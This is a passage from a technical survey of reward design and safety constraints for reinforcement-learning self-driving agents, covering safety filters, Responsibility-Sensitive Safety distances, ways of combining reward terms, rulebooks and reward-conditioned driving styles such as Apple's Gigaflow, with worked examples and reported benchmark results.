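Serious crashes are also too rare to measure. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours and argue that society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this by driving would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after every software change. A training batch is far smaller and would usually contain no fatal crash,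 so the multiplier would fall towards zero. Designers can limit something more common instead, such as following too closely, but the budget would control only a proxy for crashes. The multiplier also rises only after the agent has broken the limit, so the agent will exceed its budget during training even if the final policy does not.

One remedy is to give each state its own multiplier, λ(s). As *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) explains, the budget then applies in every state, so low costs on a quiet motorway can no longer offset high costs at a dangerous junction. But the limit is still on an expected future cost, and the learned critic that estimates it may be wrong. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) combines a state-dependent multiplier with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short trajectory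 using a model of the car's motion. On a simulated highway, the combination was safer and performed better than either method alone.

### Filters at run time

A filter checks each action or trajectory that the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a limit. The simplest version, often called a safety layer, picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and the limit requires braking at 2 m/s² or more, the car brakes at 2 m/s². *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a version that predicts the cost of each action with a learned linear approximation, so its protection depends on how accurate that approximation is.

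Another version limits how fast the car may use up its safety margin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the condition as

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(current state),

where h is the margin and κ is a fraction chosen by the designer. With κ = 0.2, a car that is 10 metres further back than it needs to be may give up at most 2 metres in the next step and 1.6 in the one after. The margin can shrink but never reaches zero.

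Companies also filter whole trajectories. In PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, an automated truck's planner proposes several trajectories, and a safety layer named Guardrails checks them for collisions and other basic faults before the truck commits to one. The system in Nuro's *CIMRL* drops candidates whose predicted risk is too high and samples from the rest. If no candidate passes, a separate recovery policy takes over. Every filter needs such a fallback, because a moving car still needs a trajectory to follow when the filter rejects all the candidates.

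Adding a filter changes what the agent learns. If the policy proposes accelerating and the filter brakes instead, the critic must learn from the braking, or the agent may learn that accelerating in that situation is harmless. Kamran used a filter that allowed an action only if the car could still complete an emergency manoeuvre under worst-case assumptions about other traffic, and also trained the policy to trigger the filter as rarely as possible. At simulated junctions with blocked views and noisy sensors, the agent cut average driving time by up to 50% compared with a standard learning agent. It needed up to 83% fewer interventions than a rule-based policy, although its drives took slightly longer.

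### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A filter needs a definition of "unsafe". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They begin by giving up on absolute safety. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with others on every side, cannot prevent them all from hitting it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it in the car park. RSS requires only that the car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

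- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS imagines that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, which is the worst it could do, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

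d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is its minimum braking, and B is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², while the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres during its response time and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The required gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

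If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond properly: it may accelerate by no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, as long as that car does not brake harder than B or reverse. The proof depends on the assumed values, and so does the size of the gap:

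| Assumption | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| Rear car also brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 68 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², as on ice | 101 m |

The last row illustrates an objection in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that conditions can make a situation unsafe even when every car has followed the rules. A car that keeps 43 metres behind another on a dry road suddenly needs 101 metres if it reaches a patch of ice that the front car has already crossed. The filter also needs correct measurements of speed, distance and grip, so perception errors undermine its theoretical guarantee.

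### The gaps that people keep

At 20 m/s, human drivers usually leave a gap of less than 43 metres. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification and Calibration of Microscopic Traffic Simulation* (2024) measured gaps on American freeways, using more than 1,600 hours of driving by 1,738 people in daylight and good weather. At 35 to 50 mph, a range that includes 20 m/s, the median gap was 31 metres and three quarters of gaps were 42 metres or less. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found a mean time gap of 1.42 seconds on highways, which is about 28 metres at 20 m/s.

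Althoff and Lösch reached a more encouraging result in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using recordings of several thousand vehicles on an American boulevard and a highway. With a human reaction time of 2 seconds, 52% of the gaps on the boulevard and 61% on the highway were too short to be safe. With the 0.3 seconds they assumed for an automated car, only 3% and 1% were too short. They concluded that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit into traffic.

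The safe distances differ mostly because of different assumptions about braking. Althoff and Lösch assume that both cars brake at 8 m/s², so two cars at the same speed need only the distance covered during the reaction time, or 6 metres at 20 m/s. The 43-metre gap allows for a rear car that might brake only half as hard as the front one. A designer who can guarantee strong braking in the automated car can therefore let it follow much more closely without loosening the limit.

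Other drivers can still make the automated car break the limit by merging in front of it. Just after a merge, the gap was too short even for the automated car in 11% of cases on the boulevard and 14% on the highway. Leaving a larger gap invites such merges, but following closely does not prevent them, since many drivers in the recordings moved into gaps that were already unsafe.

### An obstacle behind a solid line

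Suppose a van has broken down in the car's lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. With the penalty from the first worked example, the agent crosses once the delay is long enough, and it would do the same to overtake a slow cyclist. With a budget that allows line crossing for 1% of driving time, the agent crosses wherever that gains the most reward, whether or not a broken-down van is in the way.

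A filter that forbids all crossing of the double yellow line makes the car wait behind a van blocking its lane until someone moves the van. The car and the van then form a larger obstacle for everyone behind them, as the chapter in *Autonomes Fahren* points out. The chapter suggests treating the line as a soft constraint, with a weight that can fall when the lane is blocked. But *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that lowering the weight may be wrong where the car cannot see oncoming traffic in time, however much its passengers want to move. A Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such design choices on a real car, on a two-lane road with an obstacle and a double yellow line.

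Another solution is to write the exception into the limit. The car may cross the line only if its lane is blocked and it can see that the oncoming lane will stay clear for long enough. If it starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s² and needs 30 metres to get past, it spends about 5.5 seconds in the wrong lane. An oncoming car at 20 m/s covers 110 metres in that time, so the car needs a clear view of at least 140 metres, plus a margin. It should not pass with a shorter view, however long it has waited. The hard limit then protects against the head-on collision the line is there to prevent, and the line becomes a rule with a stated exception. The exception is hard to apply because a broken-down van can look much like a van waiting at a red light.

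### Which limits are hard, and who decides

Like the solid line, a limit on acceleration can need exceptions. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a car with two hard limits, one on acceleration, including braking, and one on its distance from pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps out late, the car cannot respect both. In a toy simulation, a policy with only the acceleration limit hit more pedestrians than the expert driver it had learned from, because it could not brake hard enough. Most people would give up the comfort of gentle braking to avoid hitting a pedestrian, so the acceleration limit was a matter of style. A designer can test any proposed limit by looking for a situation in which a good driver would break it. A rule against causing collisions passes this test better than most traffic rules do.

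Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the RSS parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness, which can differ from place to place. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) builds the user's risk preference into the safety constraint. This is hard to justify for a limit on collisions, because the people in the other cars share the risk of a tight merge and did not choose it.

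In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the engineer Chris Gerdes argues that an automated car should break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision, and that this is largely consistent with the law. For example, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. On a strict reading, this principle would not let the car behind the van cross the line, because it can avoid a collision by staying where it is.

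Safety limits can also be too strict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only when no other driver would have to adjust. In dense traffic, this car would rarely find a gap and would hold up everyone behind it. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. PlusAI mentions the cautious driver who is hit from behind after a legal but unexpected manoeuvre.

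## Combining safety, comfort and progress in one number

Designers can enforce the hard limits outside the reward with a filter or a constraint, but the reward still has to balance everything else, and many designers include the limits in it as well. A car that slows down behind a cyclist gains safety and loses progress, but the agent receives a single number for both. How the designer combines the terms determines which losses the agent can offset with gains elsewhere.

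### Four ways to combine terms

The first worked example uses a weighted sum, which lets a gain in any term offset a loss in any other, at a rate set by the weights.

A product reward multiplies its terms, usually after scaling each to between 0 and 1. One very low score shrinks the whole reward, which is why *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) multiplies its terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability.

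Tiers settle safety first. Every trajectory that passes the safety checks scores higher than every trajectory that fails them, whatever progress either makes.

Termination ends the episode when the car commits a serious infraction, such as a collision. The agent loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the drive, so the penalty depends on how much reward remained.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a planner proposes three trajectories through the same junction. The table's scores for safety margin, comfort and progress are invented. The weighted sum uses weights of 0.3 for safety, 0.1 for comfort and 0.6 for progress. The last column uses a tiered formula from *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026). This formula leaves out comfort and is set out in full later in this section.

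| Trajectory | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Sum | Product | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and slow | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.40 | **2.60** |
| Safe and brisk | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 | **0.43** | 2.55 |
| Fast with a near miss | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | **0.74** | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Each method gives a different winner. The near miss has the highest sum because its extra progress outweighs the lost safety, but this result is sensitive to the weights. Moving 0.1 of weight from progress to safety changes the sums to 0.70, 0.71 and 0.66, and the near miss drops from first place to last.

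The product has no weights in this example, but it still trades safety and comfort against progress. The ranking depends on ratios, so the brisk trajectory wins because it makes 50% more progress than the slow one, while its safety score is only 20% lower and its comfort score 10% lower. With tiers, the near miss scores far below the others because it fails the safety check. Of the two safe trajectories, the slow one scores slightly higher because its wider margin adds 0.10, while the brisk one's extra progress adds only 0.05.

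Termination would not penalise the near miss, because nothing was hit. It discourages such driving only because the same manoeuvre sometimes ends in a crash.

### Sums, weights and context

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues cite 13 papers that add their reward terms without weights and nine that tune the weights by hand. Even without weights, terms with larger numerical values dominate the sum, so the terms don't count equally. The review's main criticism is that a sum doesn't rank its terms by priority, so conflicts between safety and progress are settled only by the relative sizes of their terms.

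The reviewers also point out that the best weights can change with the situation or the manoeuvre. A progress weight that suits joining a busy motorway may be far too high in a residential street. In five of the papers they cite, the reward switches between values according to conditions in the scene, but the list of conditions soon becomes unmanageable in real traffic. The reviewers suggest using reward machines instead. A reward machine divides a task into stages, such as approaching a junction, waiting and crossing. It gives each stage its own reward and specifies what moves the car from one stage to the next. Someone still has to define the stages and transitions, and the reviewers acknowledge the risk of over-engineering.

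A year later, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tried to express priorities through the weights themselves in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. They scaled every term to the same range, sorted the terms into levels and gave each level a quarter of the weight of the one above. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, speed and lane position 0.25, and comfort 0.0625. Arriving, crashing or leaving the road ends the drive, and these outcomes have a weight of 50.

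The new risk term converts the distance to the most threatening vehicle or obstacle into a penalty, using safe distances adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so the agent loses reward for driving too close even when no collision follows. The researchers trained agents with and without this term and tested them in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

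| Terms in the reward | Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 0.5 | 42.5% | 23.2% | 34.2% |
| + speed, lane position, comfort | 0.5 | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% |
| + risk | 0.5 | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% |
| Traffic rules and progress | 1.0 | 61.9% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| + speed, lane position, comfort | 1.0 | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| + risk | 1.0 | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

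Across the three traffic densities tested, adding the risk term cut collisions by an average of 21 percentage points, but it also brought back departures from the road, which the lane term had almost eliminated. The researchers call this a necessary trade-off. The incentive to keep away from other vehicles probably pushed the agent towards the edge. It is less likely that the agent left the road to avoid the penalty for a crash, because the reward penalises leaving the road at least as heavily. Even the best agent crashed in more than a third of drives in dense traffic, so these results compare rewards and do not demonstrate safe driving.

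The researchers give progress a high weight in this scheme because an agent that earns too little for moving may learn to stand still. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports that adding progress to a reward made only of safety terms substantially raised the model's score on the second version of NAVSIM, to 82.4, and that adding comfort raised it further, to 85.3.

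### Products and termination in CaRL

Jaeger and colleagues designed *CaRL* to avoid trading separate rewards against one another. At each step the agent receives

r = (share of the route completed) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

Completing the route is the only source of reward, and a whole route is worth 100 points. The factors p are 1 when the car drives properly and fall towards 0 when it commits a minor infraction:

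- Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane reduces the factor to 0.
- Drifting from the centre of the nearest lane lowers it gradually, to 0 on the lane marking.
- Speeding lowers it gradually, to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit.
- Coming within a second of a predicted collision halves it for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.
- Breaking comfort limits lowers it to between 0.5 and 0.92 for the same period, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds.

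The episode ends if the car collides, runs a red light, misses a stop sign, leaves the road or route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for everything else.

This reward handles the broken-down van from the previous section fairly well. A car that crosses the line to pass the van earns no reward on that stretch but can still earn it on the rest of the route, while a car that waits behind the van earns nothing until the episode ends.

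The lane-centre factor is a hint about how to drive, even though Jaeger and colleagues want the reward to specify only what to do. They explain that without it the agent still learned to drive but ignored lanes, which looked unnatural. In nuPlan they allowed half a metre of movement without penalty because a good driver sometimes moves over for parked cars.

For comparison, a second set of agents trained with the reward from Roach, a widely used CARLA planner from 2021. Roach's reward is dense, meaning it gives detailed feedback at every step. It adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading calculated by hand-written rules. Both sets trained with PPO, using mini-batches of two sizes. A mini-batch is the set of recorded steps that the algorithm uses for one update of the network. The table gives CARLA driving scores, averaged over five training runs.

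| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The detailed hints helped with small mini-batches, but with large ones Roach's agent failed to learn because it got stuck standing still on many routes. A stationary car in the right place still earns the full position and heading rewards and loses only the speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help an agent start driving again. Some Roach agents also waited at green lights, because the desired speed at a red light is zero and a stationary car there earns the full speed reward.

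Larger mini-batches matter because they let many simulators work in parallel. Training on 30 times as much data, with still larger mini-batches, raised CaRL's driving score from 31 to 64 on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes. Roach scored 22 there with its original settings and much less data. PDM-Lite, a planner built from hand-written rules, scored 73, but it had information about the staged hazards that no real car would have.

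In nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. The best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version whose reward combined progress with time to collision, comfort and speed compliance, weighted as in nuPlan's scoring formula, and doubled the training data. This version scored 93.9 and 93.1, making it the first purely learned planner to beat the rule-based one in both settings.

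So a sum can do better than a product when it matches the test, although the extra data may explain part of the gain. The same kind of sum did worse in CARLA, because a parked car gets the full score for comfort, speed compliance and time to collision. In nuPlan the car starts each scene at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it cannot stay parked.

### Where products and termination fall short

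Multiplying reward factors can remove the feedback an agent needs to learn. An untrained agent cannot avoid driving jerkily, so if the comfort factor fell to 0 for jerky driving, its reward would always be 0, even when it drove better in other ways. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the factor above 0 for any infraction an untrained agent cannot avoid. Such a factor no longer sets a hard limit, because if a close call halves the reward, an agent that can more than double its progress by driving close to other vehicles still earns more.

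Termination has a clear advantage over a fixed penalty at a red light. A CaRL agent that runs the light loses 1 point and the rest of the route, while one that waits loses only time. Later rewards in normal driving are never negative, so no delay can make running the light the better choice. In the solid-line example, by contrast, a long enough delay always made the infraction the better choice.

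Risky manoeuvres are different because they may not end in an infraction. Suppose a car can pull out now or wait five seconds for a clear road. With CaRL's discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, waiting reduces the value of the rest of the drive to 61%. If the only penalty for a crash were losing the reward for the rest of the drive, pulling out would have the higher return whenever the risk of crashing was below 39%. The extra 1-point penalty lowers that threshold slightly, but it is still far above the risk a passenger would accept. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that an untrained agent does not learn to avoid driving. As a result, the reward also fails the parking test from the audit by Knox and colleagues: a car that crashes halfway earns about 49 points before discounting, compared with 0 for one that never sets off.

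Termination also deters collisions less near the end of a route, when little reward remains to be lost. In nuPlan, where scenes continue for 15 seconds even after the car has finished its route, agents drove aggressively to earn progress reward early and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every step the car survived, worth 60 of the 100 available points.

### Tiers in RefineDrive

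Sun and colleagues published *RefineDrive* in September 2026. It improves a model that has already learned from human driving and that plans four seconds ahead from a camera image and the car's recent motion. In the reinforcement learning stage, each trajectory receives

R = 2.0 F + 1.0 (1 − 0.5 F) S + 0.25 F P.

F is 1 if the trajectory avoids collisions that would be the car's fault, stays on the drivable area and passes the time-to-collision check, and 0 otherwise. S is a continuous safety score between 0 and 1, based on the car's smallest margins and on how late any violation happens. P is progress, also between 0 and 1.

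For an unsafe trajectory, F is 0, so the formula reduces to R = S and the reward lies between 0 and 1. For a safe trajectory, it becomes 2 + 0.5 S + 0.25 P, which lies between 2 and 2.75. Every safe trajectory therefore scores at least one point higher than any unsafe one. The continuous score also preserves feedback that multiplying the terms can lose, since a trajectory that leaves the road late and by a few centimetres scores higher than one that leaves it early and by a metre.

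Sun and colleagues compared training on this reward with training directly on the NAVSIM score, which, like nuPlan's, combines a weighted average with a product. Both versions started from the same model. The figures are NAVSIM scores out of 100.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
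| NAVSIM score as reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Tiered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training on the NAVSIM score increased progress partly by allowing more collisions and near misses. The tiered reward reached the same progress without that increase. It led to collisions in 1.3% of scenes, compared with 1.8% for the NAVSIM score. Collisions are rare on this benchmark, so this half-point difference is large in relative terms.

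The reward contains no term for lane position or comfort. On the second version of NAVSIM, RefineDrive scored 94.4 for lane keeping, compared with 97.7 for DriveFine, a rival model with a slightly higher overall score.

Another of the study's experiments shows that a tiered reward does not guarantee safety. Sun and colleagues normally teach the model to correct its own failed trajectories before the reinforcement learning stage. When they skipped this step and applied the same tiered reward, progress rose to 88.8, but the collision score fell to 97.8, below the starting model's 98.6.

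This can happen because the tiers rank individual trajectories, while training maximises the average reward. Suppose a typical safe trajectory earns 2.5 and a typical unsafe one 0.5. If a gain of 0.1 in average progress adds 0.025 to the average reward, it offsets one extra unsafe trajectory in every 80. On average, the gap between the tiers therefore works like a large but finite penalty, which can't guarantee a hard limit because other gains can outweigh it.

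Other studies on NAVSIM differ on how much the form of the reward matters. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), training on the benchmark's score did more damage than Sun and colleagues found. Progress makes up 5/12 of the weighted average and is relatively easy to improve, so the model learned to drive aggressively. Collisions and departures from the road increased so much that the overall score fell below the original model's. The paper's remedy is to train for progress first and then for safety.

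*CARE-Drive* (2026) found little benefit from rewarding progress only when a trajectory was safe. Adding such a term to the NAVSIM score raised the result from 88.7 to 88.8, and doubling the term's coefficient brought it slightly below 88.7. The starting model and the earlier stages of training seem to matter at least as much as the reward formula.

### Rulebooks

RefineDrive has two tiers, but a designer may want many. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to choose trajectories. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, though some pairs can be left unranked. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, for example by the time spent above the speed limit.

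Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-priority rule less than y does. Compliance with lower-priority rules cannot make up for a worse violation of a higher one. For example, if the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, a car that cannot stop in time crosses the line to avoid a collision.

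The unranked pairs matter in another of the paper's examples, where a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. Not getting stuck has the highest priority. Staying in lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank below it, with no ranking between them. Both ways of passing are then better than stopping, but neither is better than the other. A weighted sum would always compare the two, even if the designer had never considered which was better.

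A planner has to choose one trajectory, so developers add priorities until no relevant ties remain. Censi and colleagues tried ranking lane keeping and clearance in both orders on nuTonomy's research platform. The path passed with little clearance when lane keeping ranked first, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance did. If every rule has its own rank, the result is a lexicographic order, which compares trajectories by the highest-ranked rule, then by the next rule if they tie, and so on.

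The order of priorities can affect how severe a crash is. In one test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle there at a lower speed. When avoiding fault ranked first, it stayed in its own lane, even though it would hit the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed.

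Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. They used about 15 rules in nuTonomy's cars and estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen groups. *LexiSafe* (2026), which applies a strict order of priorities to learning from recorded data, shows how that order affects driving. In a driving simulator, its agent reduced crashes first and speeding second, or the reverse, depending on the order the researchers specified.

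### When a trivial safety gain outranks progress

Strict priority can favor the worse option when the top rule measures something continuous, such as distance from other vehicles. Suppose a parked car scores 1.00 for clearance and 0 for progress, while a car driving normally scores 0.99 and 0.8. Strict priority ranks the parked car higher. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* raises this objection and warns that noise in the agent's value estimates makes the problem worse, since the tiny difference in clearance may not be real.

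Designers can avoid the problem in several ways. In their lane-blocking experiment, Censi and colleagues stopped counting clearance beyond a set distance, so a car already that far away gained nothing by moving further. RefineDrive's only strict requirement is that a trajectory pass the safety checks. Among safe trajectories, it trades margin against progress, and its formula gives the moving car a score of 2.695 and the parked one 2.5.

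*Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes an agent that estimates a separate range of possible returns for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. The agent first compares the available actions on safety and discards those that are worse by more than a tolerance. Actions within the tolerance count as equal, and the agent compares them on the next objective.

The study compared this agent, whose priorities are ordered, with one trained on a weighted sum of the same terms, using weights set by the method from *Balancing Progress and Safety*. At simulated junctions, the ordered agent succeeded in 82%, 68% and 64% of drives as traffic grew denser, compared with 74%, 51% and 43% for the weighted-sum agent. In the densest traffic, it crashed in 35% of drives, compared with 54%. Not ranking risk and lane keeping against each other made little difference as long as training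 also followed the order.

The tolerance is one more number to choose, and the 2024 review had already criticised ordered methods for needing hand-tuned thresholds. Lowering the tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2, which makes the order stricter, improved the results. The study did not report results for a tolerance of zero, which would have shown whether strict priority leaves the car standing still.

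## Driving-style weights

Within the hard safety limits, a car can still drive in many ways, and style weights select among them. Changing a style weight should alter how the car drives without affecting its safety. A passenger who asks for more comfort may arrive two minutes later but should face the same risk of a crash. A designer can test this by changing only one weight and counting collisions and traffic offences. If the counts change, the weight affects safety as well as style.

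This test is hard to pass with a weighted sum, because raising any other weight makes the collision penalty relatively smaller. Raising a style weight can therefore loosen a safety limit even if no one changes the limit itself.

### Reward conditioning in Gigaflow

If a designer fixes the weights before training, each new style needs a new policy. Reward conditioning avoids this by giving the policy its own reward weights as an input, so that one network can drive in many styles. Apple's Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applies the idea on a very large scale:

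1. The simulator places up to 150 agents on a map and gives each one a destination, with up to three waypoints on the way.
2. It draws a separate set of reward weights for each agent at random. The agent keeps them for the whole drive.
3. At every step, the policy receives the agent's surroundings and that agent's weights, but not the weights or destinations of the others.
4. The reward function scores the step using the same weights.
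5. PPO updates one shared network from the experience of all the agents.

The main terms and their ranges are as follows.

| Term | Reward or penalty | Range of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint and for the destination | Fixed, but the car must come within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | The weight, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | The weight | 0 to 3 |
| Red light | The weight, for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
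| Comfort | The weight, for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the car exceeds | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | A penalty for facing the wrong way, with an extra part that grows with speed | 0.00025 to 0.025; extra part 0 to 1 |
| Lane centre | A penalty per metre from a preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075; position up to 0.5 m either side of the centre |
| Reversing | A penalty per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |

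The reward also includes a small bonus for moving forward and a tiny penalty for time spent moving, both with fixed weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues count 12 conditioning parameters, 10 of which vary in the published ranges.

Suppose two agents approach the same queue at the same speed, one with a comfort weight of 0.1 and the other with a weight of 0. If both brake harder than 3 m/s² for five steps, the first loses at least 0.5 points, half the value of a waypoint, and the second loses none. Since both agents observe the same road, the network can predict their different returns only by using the weights, so it learns to brake early when the comfort weight is high. After training, a user can select a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

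Varying the weights also makes the traffic less predictable. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow. Because an agent cannot see its neighbours' weights, it has to cope with all of these driving styles. The self-play study on a map of Tartu also found that reward conditioning works.

### Scale and results

Gigaflow's agents drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs and used no recordings of human drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested a single policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them.

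| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

Apple's researchers devised the Waymax score themselves because the simulator provides only separate measures. They multiplied progress by the share of scenes in which the car neither collided nor left the road.

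In a longer test, the researchers set the collision, road and red-light weights to the top of their ranges for every car and removed the artificial disturbances used in training. The simulated cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with drivers who are not all equally cautious.

The long test used only this one set of weights, so it shows that a safe setting exists but doesn't show that a passenger could change the comfort or lane weights and stay equally safe. Showing that would require holding the three safety weights at their maximum, varying the rest and reporting the incident rate at each setting.

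Several of Gigaflow's parameters are not style weights under the definition above. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run red lights, and they vary the collision weight to produce agents with different tolerance for risk. Varying these weights is useful for creating difficult traffic in training, but a car on the road should not let its passengers adjust them.

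### Which parameters changed the driving most

To find out which parameters mattered, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random parameter sets and ran the policy with each in several nuPlan scenes. They grouped similar trajectories into clusters and used mutual information to find the parameter whose value best predicted a trajectory's cluster. They then fixed that parameter and repeated the analysis to find the next.

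| Rank | Parameter | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preferred position in the lane | With a bias to the right it chose the left lane, where it could be further from the road edge, and vice versa |
| 2 | Distance at which a goal counts as reached | With a short distance it changed lanes to pass closer to the goal |
| 3 | Lane-centre weight | With a high weight it stayed in its lane even when changing would have brought more progress |
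| 4 | Comfort weight | With a weight near zero it turned more sharply, which kept it within its lane |
| 5 | Lane-direction weight | With a low weight it was willing to make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it |
| 6 | Extra lane-direction penalty for speed | With a low weight it took a wider, more comfortable turn |

None of the three safety weights appears in the list, but they may still be important. Agents with collision weights of 1 and 3 may drive identically in a scene where a crash is unlikely, and the clusters cannot show a difference that would appear only in an emergency. The ranking also depends on how widely each parameter varied.

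The first result is the most surprising because the parameter moves the preferred position by at most half a metre. It had more influence than any other parameter because it changed which lane the car chose. A passenger who wanted the car slightly further right within its lane could end up in the lane to the left.

### Other ways to offer a choice of styles

Gigaflow's reward function adds up the terms before they reach the critic, whereas multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps them separate. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-driven agent in CARLA whose reward is a list of five numbers. The first covers basic driving, including collisions, lane keeping and progress, and the passenger cannot change its weight. The other four cover aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency.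 A preference vector of four weights that add up to 1 sets how much each of these counts.

The critic predicts a separate return for each of the five, so the algorithm can reuse a recorded drive by calculating its return under a different preference vector. A training term penalises the critic when its vector of predictions points in a different direction from the preference vector.

In a right turn at a T-junction, the agent reached about 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all of it on comfort. Its sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with the weight on comfort and peaked at 4.2 m/s² with the weight on aggressiveness. In 480 further drives, a higher comfort weight reduced average jerk and a higher aggressiveness weight increased it.

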